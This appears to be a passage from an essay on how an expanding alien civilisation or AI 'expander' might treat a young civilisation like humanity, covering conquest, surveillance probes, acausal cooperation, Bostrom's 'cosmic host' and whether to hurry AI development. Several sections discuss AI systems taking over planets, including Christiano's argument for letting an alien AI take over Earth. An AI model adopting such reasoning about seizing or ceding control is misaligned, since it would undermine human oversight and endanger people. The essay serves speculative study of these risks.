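The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that aggression and attachment to territory come from natural selection, and that minds able to copy and redesign themselves would leave such instincts behind. If diversity did lead to war, humans would face that danger on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach.

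Ćirković also thinks that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in war between stars, because they can gather their forces at home while attackers must send theirs across light-years. Like Sandberg's mature civilisations, defenders who were losing could destroy everything worth stealing except the star itself. Plunder would make little sense anyway, because even a galaxy 99 per cent settled would have billions of undefended stars. He dismisses Torres's suggestion of weapons that destroy whole galaxies, because tearing the Milky Way apart would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted into energy.

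The point about instincts barely weakens the case for colonising first, because a paperclip maximiser needs no territorial instinct. The balance between attack and defence matters much more. If Ćirković is right, an expander can hold the surrounding stars indefinitely and does not need to take the planet. It has a stronger reason to take the planet if Torres is right, because a civilisation left in the middle of its territory is a lasting danger. But in that case the expander would also have to fear its own colonies, so removing one young civilisation would hardly make it safe.

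On either view, the young civilisation would have little protection. Ćirković makes an exception for wars in which one side has far better technology, and he allows that humans and aliens could fight such a war. He thinks that if Torres were right about war in space, humans who stayed on Earth would be easy prey. If Torres were wrong, they might live in a kind of zoo surrounded by considerate aliens, but would never realise their potential. In Bostrom's classification that would still be an existential catastrophe. Surrounding a civilisation is therefore a serious harm, though a much smaller one than destroying it, and a witness that punishes conquest might also punish surrounding.

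### Watching before deciding

In the zoo hypothesis, aliens may be leaving the Earth alone until humans mature. In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman suggest milestones the aliens might be waiting for, such as a serious programme of sending messages, a sustainable economy or international unity. The observers could hide among the asteroids, where searches for mining or waste heat might find them. They might also enclose the Earth in a simulated sky that makes the universe look empty.

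The usual objection to this explanation of the silent sky is that it requires every alien group to obey the ban on contact, and a single dissident group could break it. This is much less of a problem for one expander choosing its own policy, because it only has to control its own probes and keep other visitors away.

A probe already near the planet can wait and take it only if the inhabitants prepare to expand. With an even chance of expansion and a 1 per cent chance of punishment, taking the planet at once is 400.9 units better than leaving it alone. If a later takeover is no harder, stopping an expansion in time leaves the expander 900.9 units better off than letting it happen. There is only an even chance that the probe will need to act, so waiting is better than taking the planet at once if the probe has more than an 89 per cent chance of acting in time.

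If the chance of expansion is 20 per cent, the probe needs only a 56 per cent chance of working. If the chance of expansion is 5 per cent, taking the planet at once is a mistake, so even an unreliable probe is better. By waiting, the expander avoids the risk of being punished for conquering a civilisation that would have stayed at home. Waiting works badly if young civilisations go from harmless to unstoppable within a few years, as they do in the technological explosion.

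Baum and colleagues describe a scenario in which hidden observers check whether humans can become sustainable before developing interstellar travel. The observers would be harmless for now, but might later help or attack humanity.

Watching also provides information, which Lane considers the main attraction of a living planet. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host?*, an essay on ethics among advanced civilisations, the futurist John Smart thinks that variety among civilisations helps intelligence grow, and that messages from outside would make their recipients more alike. An expander that accepted this would have a reason to spare the planet and keep silent. However, Smart expects advanced civilisations to turn inward to ever smaller and denser machinery, so in his account they would hardly expand at all.

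### Trade and moral concern

An expander could make most goods itself and learn a great deal about a planet without trading for the information. The inhabitants could instead offer to limit their own expansion. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that human goals seem fairly easy to satisfy, since people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A civilisation with such goals might agree to settle only ten of the thousand contested systems. The expander would keep 99 per cent of them, as it would by surrounding the planet, and the inhabitants would have some room to grow. But the expander would have to rely on a promise that later generations, or an AI the inhabitants built, might break.

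Moral concern might also restrain an expander. Baum and colleagues contrast selfish aliens, who value only their own lives or welfare, with universalists, who value lives or welfare equally wherever they occur. Even universalists might not spare the Earth if they decided that they could support more lives with its resources, or that humans threatened other civilisations.

In the example, an expander that cares only about the inhabitants' survival should surround them rather than leave them alone, however much it cares, because they survive either way. Even mild moral concern could lead it to spare their planet, but it would leave them the neighbouring stars only if it valued what they would do there about as highly as its own plans.

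Like Sagan and Newman, Baum and colleagues suspect that selection favours restraint, so the civilisations that last would tend to be cooperative. They also describe an exception, a "maximally expansive" civilisation that grows as fast as it can without collapsing. It would probably use up the Earth's resources and destroy humanity if humans got in its way. Their argument is therefore a reason to think expanders are rare, but it offers little reassurance about how one would behave.

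In Paul Christiano's cooperative argument, humans who are likely to lose control of their own AI receive a program from aliens. If the aliens had succeeded in building an AI that shared the aliens' values, he thinks humans should be happy for it to take over the Earth, because humans might have been the aliens behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which civilisation they will belong to.

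The same reasoning can also favour sparing the young civilisation. An agent that did not know whether it would be the expander or the young civilisation would probably prefer a rule against conquest, because somebody will use the stars in either case and conquest wastes resources and lives. Christiano suggests that such cooperation might be justified morally, or by acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate each cooperate because they expect the other to reason similarly. Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, is sceptical.

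There is good reason to doubt that either version of the argument would persuade an expander. It already knows it is the stronger side, so the moral version will persuade it only if it cares about fairness. The acausal version works only if its decision is linked to the decision of someone able to harm it. Suppose it holds a million systems and gives up 400 by sparing a young civilisation. That is worthwhile if its restraint makes it at least 0.04 percentage points more likely that a stronger civilisation, reasoning in the same way, would spare everything it has. Only a very weak link is needed, but an alien machine with unusual goals might have no reason to think one exists.

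### Norms among mature civilisations

Bostrom's paper is about how humans should design AI, but its argument applies to any newcomer among powerful civilisations. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or a god.

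Members of the host might share norms. Advanced minds could come to hold similar values, or they could agree on rules if they can meet and predict one another's choices if they cannot. A newcomer would have a practical reason to follow these norms if how others treated it depended on how it behaved.

There might also be moral reasons. Bostrom compares the newcomer to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions want the window open. A passenger strong enough to overrule them may still have a moral reason to leave it open. Bostrom concludes that humans should build AI that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", which would be modest and cooperative, and might be allowed some resources for its own purposes.

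An expander that is unsure whether it has superiors should take this possibility seriously. But Bostrom does not argue that the norms would protect young civilisations, and he allows that older or more powerful civilisations might have more say in them. He also suggests that the host might welcome a cooperative newcomer as a trading partner and object to a quarrelsome one. The norms could then forbid an expander from conquering a peaceful young civilisation but permit it to stop one that was likely to become another expander.

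*What can we say about the cosmic host?* questions several of Bostrom's assumptions, including that alien minds would be rational in a recognisable way and could make credible commitments between stars. It also distinguishes norms, which last because several parties expect one another to comply, from domination, which needs only a stronger party that can easily impose a rule. A young civilisation can do almost nothing to reward or punish an expander, so other strong civilisations would have to uphold any norm that protected it.

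Another question in the essay is whether an expander would need fewer resources to influence the young civilisation than to conquer it. If so, the expander could persuade the civilisation to stay small, perhaps by offering knowledge or protection, without taking control of its planet.

### Staying quiet and looking harmless

The young civilisation could also make itself safer, even if it could not defend itself, by convincing the expander that it was likely to stay at home. In the earlier example, with a 1 per cent chance of punishment, colonising stopped being worthwhile when the young civilisation's chance of expanding fell below about 10 per cent.

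Baum and colleagues advise humans not to look like a rapidly expansive civilisation. They reason that aliens who want to protect civilisations in general might destroy one that threatened the rest. The aliens would be most likely to strike early in that civilisation's expansion, before it became hard to destroy. Humans may just be entering that period, because greenhouse gases are changing the light that the Earth's atmosphere sends into space. Baum and colleagues suggest leaving rising carbon dioxide, the loss of species and rapid growth out of any message, but not denying them, since aliens might already know about them and catch humans lying. They would also withhold details of human biology, which an enemy could use to design a weapon.

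Careful wording will not achieve much if the expander can study the planet directly, and a promise to stay at home would be as uninformative as a promise not to strike. Visible restraint would be better evidence. An observer would have some reason to think expansion less likely if the civilisation could launch probes but did not, or if it strictly limited how much its probes could copy themselves.

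A civilisation can also choose whether to send messages at all. *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012) models this choice as the broadcasting game mentioned earlier, in which each society either only listens or also broadcasts. Both gain if both broadcast. A society that broadcasts to a silent listener loses the resources it used to transmit, and a belligerent listener also exploits it. Nobody knows how many societies are belligerent or how many broadcast, so de Vladar averages over every possible proportion of each, treating them all as equally likely.

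The solution is to broadcast to a fraction of stars equal to about

2(*c* + 1) / *e*,

where *c* is the cost of broadcasting and *e* is the loss from exploitation, both measured in units of the basic gain from detecting a signal. If the reward from mutual contact is more than about a sixth of *e*, the model recommends only listening. This is surprising, since a greater reward seems like a reason to broadcast more. De Vladar's explanation is that when contact pays so well, a society can expect to profit with less effort.

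In the formula, de Vladar values *c* + 1 at 100 million to 1 billion euros. He sets the loss from exploitation at about 10 trillion, ten times a disputed estimate of the Iraq war's cost. This gives one broadcast for every 10,000 to 100,000 stars, or 10 to 100 targets in a search of a million stars. He reduces that to a couple because most stars will have nobody to receive the message.

The cost of a war is a poor measure of what humans would lose if an expander colonised the Earth. A century of world output, at roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, is about a thousand times de Vladar's figure. Using world output instead would reduce the rate to less than one star in a million.

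The assumption that every proportion of broadcasters is equally likely also favours sending. It implies that, on average, half of all societies are broadcasting, although decades of listening have found none. In one of de Vladar's illustrations, a society loses 1 unit by broadcasting, gains 200 from mutual contact and loses 1,000 if it is exploited. If half of all societies are belligerent, broadcasting is worthwhile under his formula only if more than 72 per cent of the others already do so.

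The model also treats the two sides as equals who play once, though de Vladar accepts that other civilisations are unlikely to be as young as humanity. He points out that human activity in space will eventually reveal the Earth, so silence only postpones the danger. But postponement is useful against an expander that has not yet noticed the planet, because the inhabitants will be better able to defend themselves when it does.

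### Naudé's advice to hurry

Naudé recommends speeding up the development of AI, because humans may need it to detect alien civilisations and defend themselves. He also wants economic growth to continue until humans can expand into the galaxy. He argues that without an artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can), an alien AI may eventually wipe humans out if nothing else does first, but that with one they have at least a small chance of survival. He also suggests keeping radio silence and not appearing rapidly expansive. This advice is hard to follow in full, because humans would have to hide their preparations to expand while making them as fast as they can.

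Spreading sooner does help against an expander that must send ships from far away. If humans begin to spread 200 years after their first detectable signals instead of 1,000, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light must start from within 18 light-years, rather than 91, to arrive before then. This makes the volume of space they could come from 125 times smaller.

Racing to superintelligence does not help against a probe that is already nearby, and it may provoke one. Suppose rapid progress in AI raises the expander's estimate of the chance that humans will spread from 5 to 50 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of punishment, the expander would do better to leave the Earth alone at the lower estimate but to take it at the higher one. Naudé's argument for striking first rests on the fear that a weak civilisation will suddenly become powerful, and a faster race to superintelligence would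 give an observer more reason for that fear.

Whether hurrying is wise therefore depends partly on where expanders are likely to be. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an expander is close enough to send ships in time if humans develop slowly, and that it would come however they behaved. If they hurry, ships could arrive in time only from a smaller volume of space, which reduces that chance to about 0.02 per cent. Suppose also that a probe may already be watching, and that it would act only if humans hurried. Hurrying then roughly halves the total danger if the chance of such a probe is 1 per cent, but more than doubles it if the chance is 5 per cent.

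Naudé's timescale also weakens the case for developing AI quickly. He cites Hanson's estimate that humans will meet a grabby civilisation in about 500 million years. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, taking an extra century to develop AI adds about one chance in five million that it arrives before humans are ready. If the extra century made humans even 1 percentage point less likely to lose control of their AI, that reduction in risk would be 50,000 times as large as the added risk. Naudé himself describes AI whose goals conflict with human ones as an existential risk, and says nobody has solved the problem of aligning the two.

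Bostrom also thinks delay is dangerous, because a civilisation that puts off superintelligence may never build it, and the host might want it built. But he worries less about short pauses that end on their own than about bans that could become permanent. Naudé has a good case against staying weak forever, since a civilisation that never matures remains easy to conquer. His case for hurrying is much weaker, unless an expander is close enough to arrive within a few centuries and would come anyway.
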